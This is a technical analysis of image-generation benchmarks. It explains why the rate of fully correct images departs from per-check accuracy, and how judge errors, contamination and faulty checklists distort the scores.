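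That advantage is too small to reverse the order. For an infographic with one check of each type, multiplying all ten pass rates still gives 0.6% for Seedream-4.5 and 0.2% for GPT-Image-1.5. GPT-Image-1.5 must therefore lead mainly because its successes are concentrated in a small set of infographics that it draws very well. It passes 38% of completeness checks, and 12% of its images pass every check. If each infographic had one completeness check, about a third of GPT-Image-1.5's images with complete data would also pass every other check, compared with about 18% for Seedream-4.5.

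Another possible explanation is that GPT-Image-1.5 had been trained on some of the infographics. To check, Tang and colleagues tested the models on 100 infographics published after December 2025, too late to be in any model's training data. Most models scored about the same, but the share of checks that GPT-Image-1.5 passed fell from 52% to 29% (the 52% is slightly below its score in the main results). Tang and colleagues regard this as possible contamination, or overlap between the benchmark and the model's training data.

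If a model had learned some of the originals, it would draw those unusually well and struggle with the rest, which is the clustering its scores suggest. Part of its 12% would then come from memorization, and a publisher with new data should expect a lower score. But the new infographics all came from one publisher, Visual Capitalist, and may simply have been harder for this model. The comparison also covers only per-question accuracy, so it doesn't show whether GPT-Image-1.5 would still beat Seedream-4.5 on the all-pass rate.

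Public votes put these two models in the same order as the all-pass rate does. On LMArena, where people choose between images from rival models, GPT-Image-1.5 ranked first and Seedream-4.5 fourth at the time of the study. This is weak support, because voters there mostly judge ordinary pictures and may care more about looks than about correct data.

### Can weak correlations produce this much clustering?

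Another of Tang and colleagues' results seems to contradict the evidence of clustering. To test whether their ten types of check overlapped, they scored every infographic on each type. Then, for each image model separately, they measured whether infographics that did well on one type also did well on another. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 0 if there is no relationship and 1 if the infographics rank in the same order on both types, and averaged the correlations over the ten models.

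The highest average was 0.21, for completeness paired with encoding and with data marks. Most pairs were below 0.10, and decoration and completeness were almost unrelated, at 0.01. Tang and colleagues conclude that the types measure largely independent aspects of an infographic. But if the checks were independent, GPT-Image-1.5 would have produced about 3 perfect images, and it produced about 72.

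For Nanobanana-Pro, the conflict disappears because small correlations add up over a list of checks. The paper gives correlations for 37 pairs of check types, which average about 0.07. In the beta-binomial model, with 8.77 checks and a per-question accuracy of 90%, a correlation of about 0.07 raises the all-pass rate from 40% to 49%. The match is partly luck, since the paper's correlations are between types of check across ten models, while the beta-binomial correlation is between single checks within one model. But it shows that even correlations this weak can noticeably raise the all-pass rate.

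The same calculation gives about 0.12 for Seedream-4.5, which is also within the range of the published correlations, and about 0.3 for GPT-Image-1.5, which is higher than the correlation for any pair in the paper.

Averaging over ten models may account for much of the difference. Several of the models fail nearly every check, so their results cannot show much correlation. Image-01, for example, passes 1% of completeness checks and 14% of title checks. If each infographic has one check of each kind, the correlation would be only about 0.25 even if every image that passed on completeness also had a correct title, because most images with correct titles would still fail on completeness. Such models lower the average, so the correlations for GPT-Image-1.5 alone could be much higher.

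The limit also affects better models when one type of check is much easier than the other. GPT-Image-1.5 passes 38% of completeness checks and 80% of decoration checks. The correlation between the two could not exceed about 0.39, even if every chart with complete data also had the right decoration. Images can therefore have a strong tendency to succeed or fail as a whole even when the correlation between an easy check and a hard one is low.

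Comparing types also misses failures that cluster within a type. An infographic may have several checks on its annotations, and they will fail together if the model garbles all the small text. This would affect the all-pass rate but wouldn't show up in the correlation between annotations and titles.

Differences between prompts are another likely source of clustering. GPT-Image-1.5's accuracy drops more sharply than any other model's as prompts get longer, and Nanobanana-Pro's drops least. If a model does well on short prompts and fails on long ones, its successes will be concentrated in the images made from short prompts. However, the benchmark has only one image per prompt, so its scores cannot separate difficult prompts from unlucky attempts.

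The two findings are therefore compatible for Nanobanana-Pro and probably for Seedream-4.5. They are compatible for GPT-Image-1.5 only if its correlations are well above the ten-model average. Its separate correlation table would show whether they are.

### Newer image models

Some newer models also have scores on this benchmark. The Chinese company SenseTime reports results for its open model SenseNova-U1-8B-MoT-Infographic and several rivals in the model card, the description that a developer publishes with a model. The last two columns of the table are calculated with the same formulas as before, assuming the full set of checks.

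| Image model | Per-question accuracy | All-pass rate | Independence prediction | Failed checks per failing image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2 | 85.6% | 34.4% | 26% | 1.9 |
| SenseNova-U1-8B-MoT-Infographic | 69.5% | 17.0% | 4% | 3.2 |
| SenseNova-U1-8B-MoT | 51.3% | 4.2% | 0.3% | 4.5 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | 50.0% | 3.0% | 0.2% | 4.5 |

Nano Banana 2 is newer than Nanobanana-Pro but scores 5 percentage points lower on per-question accuracy and 14 points lower on the all-pass rate, using the card's figures of 90.6% and 48.8% for Nanobanana-Pro. Its failing images fail just under two checks on average, so they also fit the "one or two" description. All four models produce more perfect images than they would if checks failed independently, as did the three leading models in the original study.

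SenseTime's infographic version produces four times as many images that pass every check as its general version, SenseNova-U1-8B-MoT, and more than GPT-Image-1.5. The general version had already trained on complex infographics, according to its technical report, *SenseNova-U1* (2026). The general version also scores 0.91 on GenEval, an older test with short prompts about objects, colours, counts and positions. A developer who saw only that score would have little reason to expect that 96% of its infographics contain at least one error.

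Nobody appears to have published an *IGENBENCH* score for GPT-Image-2 or OpenAI's later image models. The closest evidence comes from *BizGenEval*, Li and colleagues' benchmark of business documents. On its harder questions, GPT-Image-1.5 averaged 35.9 and Nanobanana-Pro averaged 76.7. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) gives the same score for Nanobanana-Pro and 83.2 for GPT-Image-2. If all these scores are comparable, OpenAI has overtaken Nanobanana-Pro on this kind of work, and GPT-Image-1.5's *IGENBENCH* scores of 55% and 12% are a poor guide to OpenAI's current models. But *BizGenEval* deducts points for each error, so its averages do not show how many images were entirely correct.

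The system that now has the highest *IGENBENCH* scores combines an image model with text and charts drawn by code, then repairs errors. It passes 93% of checks and 59% of whole images, according to *InfoAgent* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). Li, Li and colleagues also ran plain Qwen-Image and got 43% and 2%, while the original study got 36% and 1%. Differences of a few points between papers may therefore come from how researchers ran the test.

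## What happens as requirements are added

*IGENBENCH* takes its prompts from real infographics, which differ in length, chart type and amount of data all at once, so its results don't isolate the effect of adding one requirement. To measure that effect, other researchers build prompts from interchangeable parts and vary the number or kind of requirements.

### From three elements to ten

Kamath and colleagues wrote the 800 prompts of *GenEval 2* with templates. A template takes up to three kinds of object and adds counts, attributes and relations at random. Every prompt has between 3 and 10 of these elements, with 100 prompts of each length. "Two metal toys" has three elements, and "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven. People marked images for half of the prompts, which gives 50 images per model at each length. One person marked each image, but in a pilot, three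 people marked 200 images and all agreed on 91% of them.

Many image models do better with long descriptions, so Kamath and colleagues also had GPT-4o expand each prompt to as many as 110 words. The annotators still compared the images with the original prompts. Qwen-Image with expanded prompts did best, getting 85.3% of elements and 35.8% of whole prompts right. If elements were independent, that per-element accuracy would predict success on 62% of prompts with three elements and 20% of those with ten, with an average of 38% over the eight prompt lengths.

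The table shows the results with expanded prompts. The last column applies the same calculation to each model's accuracy.

| Image model | Elements correct | Whole prompts correct | Independence prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 85.3% | 35.8% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 84.4% | 32.3% | 35.8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 80.4% | 29.5% | 27.4% |
| Bagel | 76.8% | 22.3% | 21.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.7% | 19.0% | 13.2% |
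| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.3% | 15.8% | 12.8% |

The two best models fall slightly below the prediction and the other four are above it. Most of these gaps are small, given a standard error of about 2 percentage points, but each keeps the same direction when the models receive the original prompts.

Missing objects probably explain part of the difference. With the original prompts, Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image draw 99% of the objects, while the other four models draw between 87% and 93%. If a prompt asks for three plastic cows with bicycles in front of them, an image without cows also fails the requirements for number, material and position, so one omission can fail four elements. The two best models rarely omit objects, so their failures cluster less.

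Unequal difficulty has the opposite effect, lowering the chance that every element is right. Qwen-Image gets 99% of objects right, but only 86% of attributes, 71% of actions such as chasing, 70% of counts and 60% of relative positions. For the seven-element prompt about bicycles and cows, these rates average 81%. If each element had that average rate, all seven would be right 24% of the time, but multiplying the actual rates gives 21%. The ten-element prompt about flamingos, a sheep and croissants has a similar gap, 15% against 13%. Unequal difficulty therefore lowers the whole-image rate by roughly two points, about as much as Qwen-Image's shortfall in the table.

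The results for each length, which Kamath and colleagues give for the original prompts, show a larger problem.

| Elements in the prompt | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image, measured | 58% | 46% | 40% | 34% | 10% | 20% | 4% | 2% |
| Qwen-Image, predicted | 55% | 45% | 37% | 30% | 25% | 20% | 17% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, measured | 58% | 58% | 42% | 36% | 18% | 20% | 12% | 4% |
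| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, predicted | 60% | 51% | 43% | 36% | 31% | 26% | 22% | 18% |

For prompts with up to six elements, both models do about as well as predicted. For prompts with seven to ten, Qwen-Image gets 9% entirely right instead of the predicted 19%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image gets 13.5% instead of 24%. With 200 images per model in this range, these gaps are unlikely to be due to chance.

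A general drop in accuracy on long prompts can't explain it either. Qwen-Image would need a per-question accuracy of about 75% on the long prompts to get 9% of them entirely right. It would then need about 95% on the short prompts to reach its overall 82%. At that accuracy it would get about 80% of the short prompts entirely right, but it actually gets 45%.

The failures on long prompts must therefore be spread unusually evenly, so that nearly every image has at least one. The templates make this likely because a ten-element prompt always has at least two counts and one relation, the hardest kinds of element, while a three-element prompt may have neither. Counts and relations may also become harder in a crowded scene while objects stay easy. Kamath and colleagues note that many attribute errors come from giving one object's attribute to another, which cannot happen if there is only one object.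 They report accuracy by kind and by length separately, so their figures don't show how much harder each kind becomes as prompts get longer.

The expanded prompts raised Qwen-Image's per-question accuracy by 3.3 points, from 82.0% to 85.3%, and its share of fully correct prompts by 9.0 points, from 26.8% to 35.8%. The independence prediction for that share rose by a similar amount, 7.5 points.

### Several constraints on one scene

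The elements in *GenEval 2* mostly concern one object or a pair. *LogicVal* (Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama, 2026) also tests constraints that apply to a whole scene. Its scenes contain three to nine cubes, cylinders and spheres in eight colours and two materials. Each prompt gives the number of objects and adds one, three or six constraints. An easy constraint requires a red object somewhere in the scene, and a harder one requires every cube to have a sphere behind it.

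A logic program first confirmed that at least one scene could satisfy the whole prompt. After the models generated their images, two of the researchers recorded the objects in each one without looking at the prompt, and the program checked whether those objects met the constraints.

Gemini-3-Pro-Image, which *IGENBENCH* lists as Nanobanana-Pro, satisfied 85% of prompts with one constraint, 48% with three and 20% with six. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 satisfied 58%, 20% and 0%. Two open models, FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image, satisfied fewer than 4% of the single-constraint prompts and none of those with more constraints, even after extra training on scenes of this type.

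If the constraints were independent and equally hard, Gemini-3-Pro-Image should have satisfied 61% of prompts with three constraints (0.85³) and 38% with six (0.85⁶), but it did worse on both. GPT-Image-2 seems to match its predicted rates of 20% (0.58³) and 4% (0.58⁶).

However, a prompt with one constraint has two requirements, because it also specifies the number of objects. GPT-Image-2 often gets that number wrong. Ignoring it raises the model's success rate on single constraints from 58% to 83%, and Gemini-3-Pro-Image's from 85% to 89%. A prompt with six constraints still specifies the number of objects only once, so calculating 0.58⁶ counts that requirement six times instead of once.

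The mix of constraints also changes. The single-constraint prompts use each of 71 templates five times, and 30 of those templates are easy and concern individual objects. Each constraint in a longer prompt comes from a different one of nine classes. Only three classes are about individual objects, so a prompt with six constraints must include at least three from the other classes. Constraints in the hardest classes apply a relation to every object that meets a condition. On one of these classes, Gemini-3-Pro-Image succeeds 53% of the time and GPT-Image-2 30%.

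The next table shows the predictions adjusted for both problems. The last row is a rough estimate that assumes all nine classes are equally common in the longer prompts.

| | Gemini-3-Pro-Image, 3 constraints | Gemini-3-Pro-Image, 6 constraints | GPT-Image-2, 3 constraints | GPT-Image-2, 6 constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 48% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Simple prediction | 61% | 38% | 20% | 4% |
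| Number of objects counted once | 67% | 47% | 40% | 23% |
| Also adjusted for the mix of classes | 61% | 37% | 29% | 10% |

All four results are lower than the adjusted predictions, but there are only 25 prompts with three constraints and 25 with six. The 48% result has a standard error of 10 percentage points. With six constraints, Gemini-3-Pro-Image satisfied 5 prompts when about 9 were expected, a shortfall that would happen by chance about 6% of the time. Both models also received the same prompts, so an unusually hard batch would lower both scores.

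Constraints are still likely to interfere with one another. Moving a sphere behind a cube may satisfy one constraint but break another about which objects belong in that part of the picture. Random combinations are often impossible to satisfy, and the benchmark has 69 contradictory prompts with six constraints, compared with 25 satisfiable ones. A satisfiable prompt with six constraints may therefore allow few valid arrangements, and a model that places objects plausibly but without planning will seldom find one.

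Abraham and colleagues conclude that satisfying multiple constraints requires explicit reasoning about where to put the objects. Their results are consistent with that, but don't distinguish interference between constraints from the effects of chance and the mix of prompts. A cleaner test would give a model each prompt's six constraints separately as well as together. They ran GPT-Image-2 at its low quality setting to save money, so its absolute scores may understate what it can do.

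### Single objects and whole sets

*Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduces VVRBench, a larger benchmark that shows more clearly which requirements are hard. It has 10,000 prompts for coloured circles, squares and triangles on a plain background. One program generates the prompts, and another measures the colours, shapes and positions in the finished image. Each prompt has a complexity score that adds up its requirements, giving more weight to those that involve many objects.

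GPT-Image-2 gets 98% of prompts entirely right in each of the two simplest fifths of the benchmark, then 91%, 82% and 66% in the next three. The older and smaller GPT-Image-1-mini falls much earlier, from 74% to 37%, 12%, 5% and 2%. This is roughly what pᵏ gives for a less accurate model.

A separate set of 720 prompts is harder still. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, released in September 2026, does best, getting 21% entirely right. Its score falls from 32% on the simplest third of the prompts to 8% on the most complex third. GPT-Image-2 gets 10% overall, and no other model gets more than 8%.

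The seven models tested on the harder set rarely fail on individual objects. On average, they pass 98% of colour checks and 94% of shape checks. They fail far more often when a requirement covers every object in a group.

| Relation | Basic version | Version covering every object in a group |
|---|---|---|
| One object is left of another | 95% | 76% |
| One object is inside another | 92% | 62% |
| One object contains another | 91% | 34% |
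| Objects are the same size | 83% | 47% |

Some of the figures for the basic versions are based on only 20 checks per model, but most of the differences are too large for the small sample to matter. A check on a whole group combines several smaller checks, as the completeness checks on infographics do. Adding objects to a chart can therefore make the chart less likely to be right even if the number of checks stays the same.

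Counts that depend on other counts are also difficult. When the prompt states the number of objects, the models draw it correctly about 65% of the time. They succeed only 31% of the time when two groups must have the same number, and 33% when one group must be a multiple of another. In the last two cases, a model may have to work out the number before drawing it.

GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst is the best model overall, but it passes only 27% of checks that require each object in one group to contain a different object from another group. The much cheaper Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite-Image passes 61% of these checks, even though it gets only 7% of whole prompts right. A publisher who needs one kind of diagram may therefore choose the wrong model by looking only at the overall ranking.

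Despite these very uneven rates, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst produces many more images that pass every check than independence predicts. The published pass rates imply that it passes about 90% of its checks, with an average of 29 checks per image. If failures were independent, about 5% of its images would pass every check, but Li and colleagues measured 21%. Its failing images have about 3.6 failed checks each, compared with 3.0 under independence.

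Overlapping checks explain some of this. One extra red circle can make an image fail both the check on the number of red circles and the check that the image contains nothing else, which the model passes only 62% of the time. Differences between prompts also contribute, since the model succeeds four times as often on the simplest third of the prompts as on the most complex third.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a model must train on complex scenes to get them right. They trained two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium by rewarding images that met the requirements. One version trained only on easy prompts, and the other on prompts as complex as those in the main benchmark. On the most complex fifth of that benchmark, the version trained on easy prompts averaged 87% on counts, with partial credit for near misses, but got every count right in only 15% of images. The version trained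 on complex prompts averaged 97% and got every count right in 48% of images. The share of fully correct images was 1% after easy training and 22% after complex training.

They conclude that a model learns to meet individual requirements reliably from easy prompts, and to meet many of them together from large scenes. As evidence, they compare both versions with the untrained model on prompts more complex than any in the easy training set. Easy training improves the average count score 79% as much as complex training does, but improves how often every count is right only 55% as much.

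The same pattern could appear without any separate skill if each check passes or fails independently. Suppose easy training raises accuracy per check from 60% to 89%, and complex training raises it to 97%. Easy training then achieves 78% of complex training's gain per check. With ten checks per image, the chance of passing all of them is 1% before training, 31% after easy training and 74% after complex training, so easy training achieves only 42% of complex training's gain for whole images. Complex training clearly works better, but the comparison does not show that it teaches anything beyond greater accuracy on each requirement.

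### The same effect in written answers

Language models also beat the independence prediction. In *COMPLEXIF*, Xu and colleagues gave 14 models conversations in which the user sets one to three rules about the form of the answer. One rule requires every sentence to begin with the last word of the sentence before it. A program checks whether the final answer follows all the rules.

The average share of fully correct answers falls from 33% with one rule to 21% with two and 13% with three, while the models' accuracy on individual rules stays between 33% and 40%. All 14 models get more answers fully correct than that accuracy would predict if success on each rule were independent of the others, by an average of 3 percentage points with two rules and 6 with three.

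Xu and colleagues attribute this to some tasks making every rule in them hard to satisfy. In their analysis, 36% of the tasks were solved by no model and 4% by every model. Their selection of tasks may also contribute, because they kept a task only if a strong model had solved it at least once in eight attempts, which excludes tasks whose rules are nearly impossible to combine. The results may therefore understate the interference between rules that an ordinary user would meet.

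A second part of the benchmark has longer lists, with requirements such as keeping a certain tone, and uses mainly language models as judges. The models meet 91% of individual requirements, and tasks average 6.8 requirements each. If requirements were met independently, about 51% of answers would meet all of them, but the models average 65%. For the longest lists, with 15 to 20 requirements, the predicted rate is about 6% and the measured rate is 28%. Only 24 tasks are that long, but clustering should produce this kind of growing gap.

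### What puts a model above or below the prediction

The all-pass rate can be higher or lower than pᵏ, depending on how difficulty is distributed. It is higher when some images are much easier than others, or when one fault causes several checks to fail, because the failures are then concentrated in fewer images. It is lower when almost every image contains the same kind of hard requirement, or when meeting one requirement makes another harder to meet.

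VVRBench's harder set and *COMPLEXIF* both mix tasks of very different difficulty, and the models beat the prediction on both. *IGENBENCH* does the same with its 30 chart types. The long prompts in *GenEval 2* are more alike, and nearly all combine counts with relations. The two best models do only about half as well on them as predicted.

A publisher who makes the same kind of chart every week is closer to the second case. If every chart needs fifteen circles of the right size, there are no easy charts to raise the all-pass rate, so an estimate based on a varied benchmark will probably be too high. The publisher would learn more by generating a few dozen of those charts and counting how many are entirely right.

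## How the judge's errors distort the result

A publisher who counts the fully correct charts relies on a judge's answers. The judge may answer "no" on a requirement that the image meets (a false fail) or "yes" on one that it does not meet (a false pass). If both errors are rare, they change per-question accuracy little, but they can change the all-pass rate a lot, because a single false fail makes a perfect image count as a failure.

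### Small errors over a whole checklist

Suppose a judge wrongly fails 2.5% of met requirements, and these errors are independent. A perfect image with ten checks passes all ten with probability 0.975¹⁰, or about 78%, so the judge rejects more than a fifth of perfect images. With thirty checks, it rejects more than half.

False passes, by contrast, raise the share of images counted as fully correct. If the same judge overlooks 12% of defects, an image with one defect passes only if the judge misses it and answers the other nine checks correctly. The probability of this is 0.12 × 0.975⁹, or about 10%. For an image with two defects it is only about 1%, so false passes mostly affect images with a single defect.

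Let A be the true all-pass rate, a the share of perfect images that the judge rejects, and b the share of failing images that it accepts. Then:

measured all-pass rate = A(1 − a) + (1 − A)b

The result is too low if the perfect images the judge rejects outnumber the failing images it accepts, and too high if the reverse is true. The balance between these errors also depends on the image model, since a better model produces more perfect images for the judge to reject and fewer failing ones for it to accept. The table uses the error rates above and assumes that each failing image fails only one of its ten checks.

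| True all-pass rate | Measured all-pass rate | True per-question accuracy | Measured per-question accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 90% | 89% |
| 10% | 16% | 91% | 90% |
| 30% | 30% | 93% | 92% |
| 50% | 44% | 95% | 93% |
| 90% | 71% | 99% | 97% |

The judge's errors shift per-question accuracy by at most about 2 points, but they shift the all-pass rate by as much as 19. They also make models look more alike than they are. If the judge's error rates are the same for two models, the measured gap between their all-pass rates is the true gap multiplied by 1 − a − b, which is 0.68 here.

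A judge can measure average per-question accuracy correctly and still get the all-pass rate wrong. For example, suppose 100 images have ten checks each, and 50 images are perfect while the other 50 have two defects each. If the judge fails 2% of the 900 met requirements and passes 18% of the 100 unmet ones, it makes 18 errors of each kind and reports the correct average of 90%. But it marks only about 42 images as fully correct. It wrongly fails about nine perfect images and wrongly passes only one or two defective ones, because it has to miss both defects to pass a defective image. Random errors like these spread the failed checks over more images, so the measured all-pass rate tends to be closer to the independence prediction than the true rate is.

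*NegT2IBench* (2026), which tests image models on prompts containing negation, gives enough detail to calculate a and b for a real judge. People accepted 206 of 600 images and the benchmark's automatic judge accepted 221, a difference of only 2.5 percentage points. But the judge wrongly rejected 31 images and wrongly accepted 46, which makes a about 15% and b about 12%. If a publisher used this judge to select images, about one in five of those selected (46 of 221) would be wrong. The totals would also differ more for a better image model. If its true all-pass rate were 80%, the same error rates would give a measured rate of 70%.

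Scoring element by element distorts the result more when the judge is weak. When the vision-language model mPLUG scored the same images this way, it accepted only 8.8% of them and wrongly rejected 170 of the 206 good ones.

### How reliable is the infographic judge?

Tang and colleagues compared their judge's answers with people's and examined every disagreement. The judge, Gemini-2.5-Pro, disagreed with people on 12.12% of checks on data encoding, mostly because it missed subtle errors in sizes and proportions. It disagreed with them on 2.50% of checks on titles, 2.50% on completeness and none on ordering.

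The 12.12% is a share of all encoding checks, including those on correctly drawn charts. If half the charts in the audit had encoding errors, the judge could have passed up to 24% of those charts. The samples may also have been small, since 4 disagreements in 33 checks would give 12.12% and 1 in 40 would give 2.50%. With 4 in 33, the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 28%.

The main evidence for this judge is a correlation of 0.90 with human scores. To calculate it, Tang and colleagues drew 100 samples of 25, averaged the judge's scores and the human scores for each sample, and correlated the two sets of averages. A false pass and a false fail in the same sample cancel out. A judge that always scored 10 points too high would still have a perfect correlation. And if the samples came from image models of very different quality, the judge could achieve a high correlation just by telling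 good models from bad ones.

Even on a favourable reading, the correlation of 0.90 is weaker evidence about whole images than about averages. If all the samples came from one pool, the correlation between single answers would also be about 0.90. With equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, the judge and a person would then agree on 95% of checks. If their disagreements were independent, they would agree on all nine checks of an infographic only 63% of the time (0.95⁹).

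Nanobanana-Pro's all-pass rate of 49% could therefore be too high or too low. If the judge rejects 20% of perfect infographics and accepts 8% of failing ones, the true rate is 57%. If it rejects 5% and accepts 17%, the true rate is 41%. Both pairs of error rates are plausible for a checklist of this length, and the audit is too small to distinguish them.

Tang and colleagues also repeated part of the test with two other judges, GLM-4.5V and GPT-5-Mini, on one infographic of each chart type. The ranking of the ten image models hardly changed, but the scores did. Nanobanana passed 42% of checks according to Gemini, 53% according to GPT-5-Mini and 63% according to GLM. Nanobanana-Pro's scores were much closer together, at 89%, 92% and 91%. But for checklists of this length, the independence prediction rises from 36% at 89% accuracy to 48% at 92%, so a three-point difference between judges could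 mean a difference of about twelve points in the all-pass rate.

Gemini, as a Google judge, might favour Google's image models. Tang and colleagues argue against this because Gemini gave those models lower scores than the other judges did. This is weak evidence, because Gemini gave all ten models their lowest scores. Nanobanana-Pro's lead over Seedream-4.5 was largest under Gemini, at 27 points, compared with 18 and 23 under the other two judges. But the lead is large under every judge, so favouritism could not explain most of it.

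### Judges that say "yes" too often

Ban and colleagues tested their candidate judges against a person's answers to 1,810 checks on 100 images from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The weakest judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, answered "yes" about 11 percentage points more often than the person did. It recognised 99% of met requirements but only 49% of unmet ones. Its wrong "yes" answers were most visible on fine details, such as which of a Hindu god's eight arms held the sword and which held the bow.

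The stronger judges, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.5-27B, caught 81% to 85% of defects. Their overall accuracy of 92% to 93% implies that they also wrongly failed roughly 4% of met requirements. If errors are independent, such a judge would mark only about 29% of perfect images as fully correct on a list of thirty checks. The weaker Qwen3-VL-32B would pass about 74% of them, but also 38% of images with one defect. The judge with the best accuracy per check could therefore produce an all-pass rate that is much too low, while Qwen3-VL-32B could, by chance, be closer to the true rate for some image models.

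Some false passes occur because the judge stops checking too early. *KnowVis* (2026), a study of how well image models use world knowledge, describes a judge that passed a check as soon as it found one example that fitted. On a chart, where a single question may cover fifteen circles, such a judge could pass the question because one circle was correct. The judge also made the opposite error, treating meaningless decorative letters on an object as a failed caption, so both kinds of error can occur in the same image.

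### An ageing judge

A judge's reliability can also change as image models improve. The original GenEval, from 2023, uses an object detector trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and determines colours with CLIP. When it was released, its verdicts matched human judgments on 83% of images. Kamath and colleagues had three people assess each GenEval image from eight models released in 2022 or later.

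| Image model | GenEval's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

The detector's scores for the two oldest models were within about 3 points of the human scores, but its score for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image was 17.7 points lower. Kamath and colleagues attribute the growing gap to newer models producing images that look different from the COCO photographs the detector was trained on. Dining tables in COCO usually have people or chairs around them, and the detector failed to find a table in a newer model's picture that clearly showed one.

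Some of this gap would have appeared even if the judge had stayed equally reliable, because a better model produces more correct images that the judge can wrongly reject. A judge that wrongly rejects 20% of correct images and wrongly accepts 20% of incorrect ones would give Stable Diffusion 2.1 about 46% and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image about 76%, close to the scores in the table. Such a judge would agree with people on 80% of images, nearly the same rate as GenEval at its release.

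Fixed error rates cannot explain all of the distortion, though. People gave Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image almost the same score, but the GenEval score was 11 points lower than the human score for one and 18 points lower for the other. The errors must also depend on how the images look. Papers often report improvements of 2 or 3 points on this benchmark, much less than the 7-point difference between those two errors.

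### When the judge changes the order

A judge that misses the mistakes one image model tends to make can rank models in the wrong order. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined this for counting in *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable*. Their prompts specify a number of phones, chairs or traffic lights, or a number of parts, such as drawers in a dresser. An image passes if it has the right number and people can count the objects or parts reliably.

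Five open vision-language models, each used in four ways, judged 2,280 images that people had also judged. People passed 79% of the images. One small judge, Gemma 4, came within 3 points of that total but gave the wrong verdict on a quarter of the images. Qwen3.5-27B came within about 1 point and was wrong on 8%. The totals alone would give a user little reason to prefer one to the other.

Human annotators scored the image model Qwen-Image-2512 above FLUX.2-dev by 25 points. All 20 combinations of judge and method shrank this lead, one of them to less than half a point. The main reason was that many judges accepted traffic lights that the annotators rejected. FLUX.2-dev often drew poles with several signal heads, but the prompt's unit was one pole with one head. Many judges found a plausible number and passed the image.

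A third model, Z-Image, was close enough to FLUX.2-dev for the judge's errors to reverse their order. People scored Z-Image higher, 71% to 67%, but FLUX.2-dev led by 3 to 6 points under all four methods that used Qwen3.5-4B as the judge. The judge scored Z-Image accurately but FLUX.2-dev too high. Z-Image's lead in the human scores is small. Li and colleagues found that it might not hold on a broader set of prompts, and the order changes if the traffic lights are left out. The experiment shows that a judge can reverse a close comparison, but it does not establish which model counts better.

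Li and colleagues also measured how errors on single questions compound over a whole image. They took 1,140 images in which people could count the objects and asked Qwen3.5-27B roughly five yes/no questions about each, such as whether there were exactly four drawers or exactly five. The judge answered 97.1% of the questions correctly but accepted only the right number for just 90.4% of the images. Independent errors would have given about 86%, so the judge's mistakes were concentrated in certain images, as image models' failures often are. It was right on every chair image but on only 63% of the dresser images, so the 97.1% figure would be a poor guide for a publisher whose images resemble the dressers.

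Two larger models also miscounted. On clover images where people could count the leaflets, GPT-5.5 gave the right number only 60% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 only 57%. GPT-5.5 scored the clover images 27 points too low and the traffic lights 11 points too high. These errors partly cancelled, so its combined score was only 4 points from the human one. Newer models may count better, but a small error in the combined score would not be evidence that they do.

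People are not a perfect standard either. Two annotators in this study gave the same pass-or-fail verdict on 95% of images in a general sample and 86% of the traffic-light images. Most of their disagreements were about whether an image was countable. When both thought it was, they almost always counted the same number.

### Wrong questions and missing questions

A judge who answers every question correctly will still give a wrong verdict if the question is faulty. For *MDMR-Bench* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026), five PhD-level auditors examined the checklists for 100 tasks in which a model combines several reference pictures. They found that 37 (1.25%) of the 2,962 checks, which a language model had written, were incorrect, ambiguous or unanswerable.

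If 1.25% of checks are invalid and they are spread independently, roughly 31% of tasks with about 30 checks each would contain at least one (1 − 0.9875³⁰), or fewer if several fell on the same task. Invalid checks can change per-question accuracy by at most 1.25 points if every check counts equally. Their effect on the all-pass rate could be much larger, because a check that no image can satisfy fails every image for that prompt. An ambiguous check may not affect the result, depending on how the judge interprets it.

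Judge errors were far more common than invalid checks on this benchmark. The best judges agreed with the majority of five annotators on about 85% of checks, which would mean four or five disagreements on a list of thirty. Zheng and colleagues rank models by weighted averages, which are less sensitive to such errors. Even so, when GPT-5.4 replaced Gemini-3-Pro as the judge, three models in the middle of the table changed places.

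Leaving requirements off a checklist, by contrast, can only raise the all-pass rate, provided the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose 49% of infographics pass their checklists, but the checklists omit three requirements that matter to readers, each met 95% of the time, independently of everything else. Then only 42% of the infographics would meet every requirement.

Comparing checklists from different writers gives some idea of how much a list can leave out. When Ban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write a second, longer set of checks for the same prompts, the scores of all eleven image models fell by 5 to 9 percentage points. The new questions must have been harder on average, perhaps because they covered details that the first list had omitted or combined. Ban and colleagues attribute the fall to the larger number of questions, but that alone would not lower an average. The all-pass rate would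 fall both because there were more questions and because they were harder.

Unwanted additions are easy to leave off a checklist because the prompt seldom mentions them. Zheng and colleagues include checks for unrequested changes, such as an altered background. GPT-Image-1.5 passed 90% of the checks on following instructions but only 57% of the checks for unrequested changes, its main weakness, which a checklist based only on the instructions would have missed.

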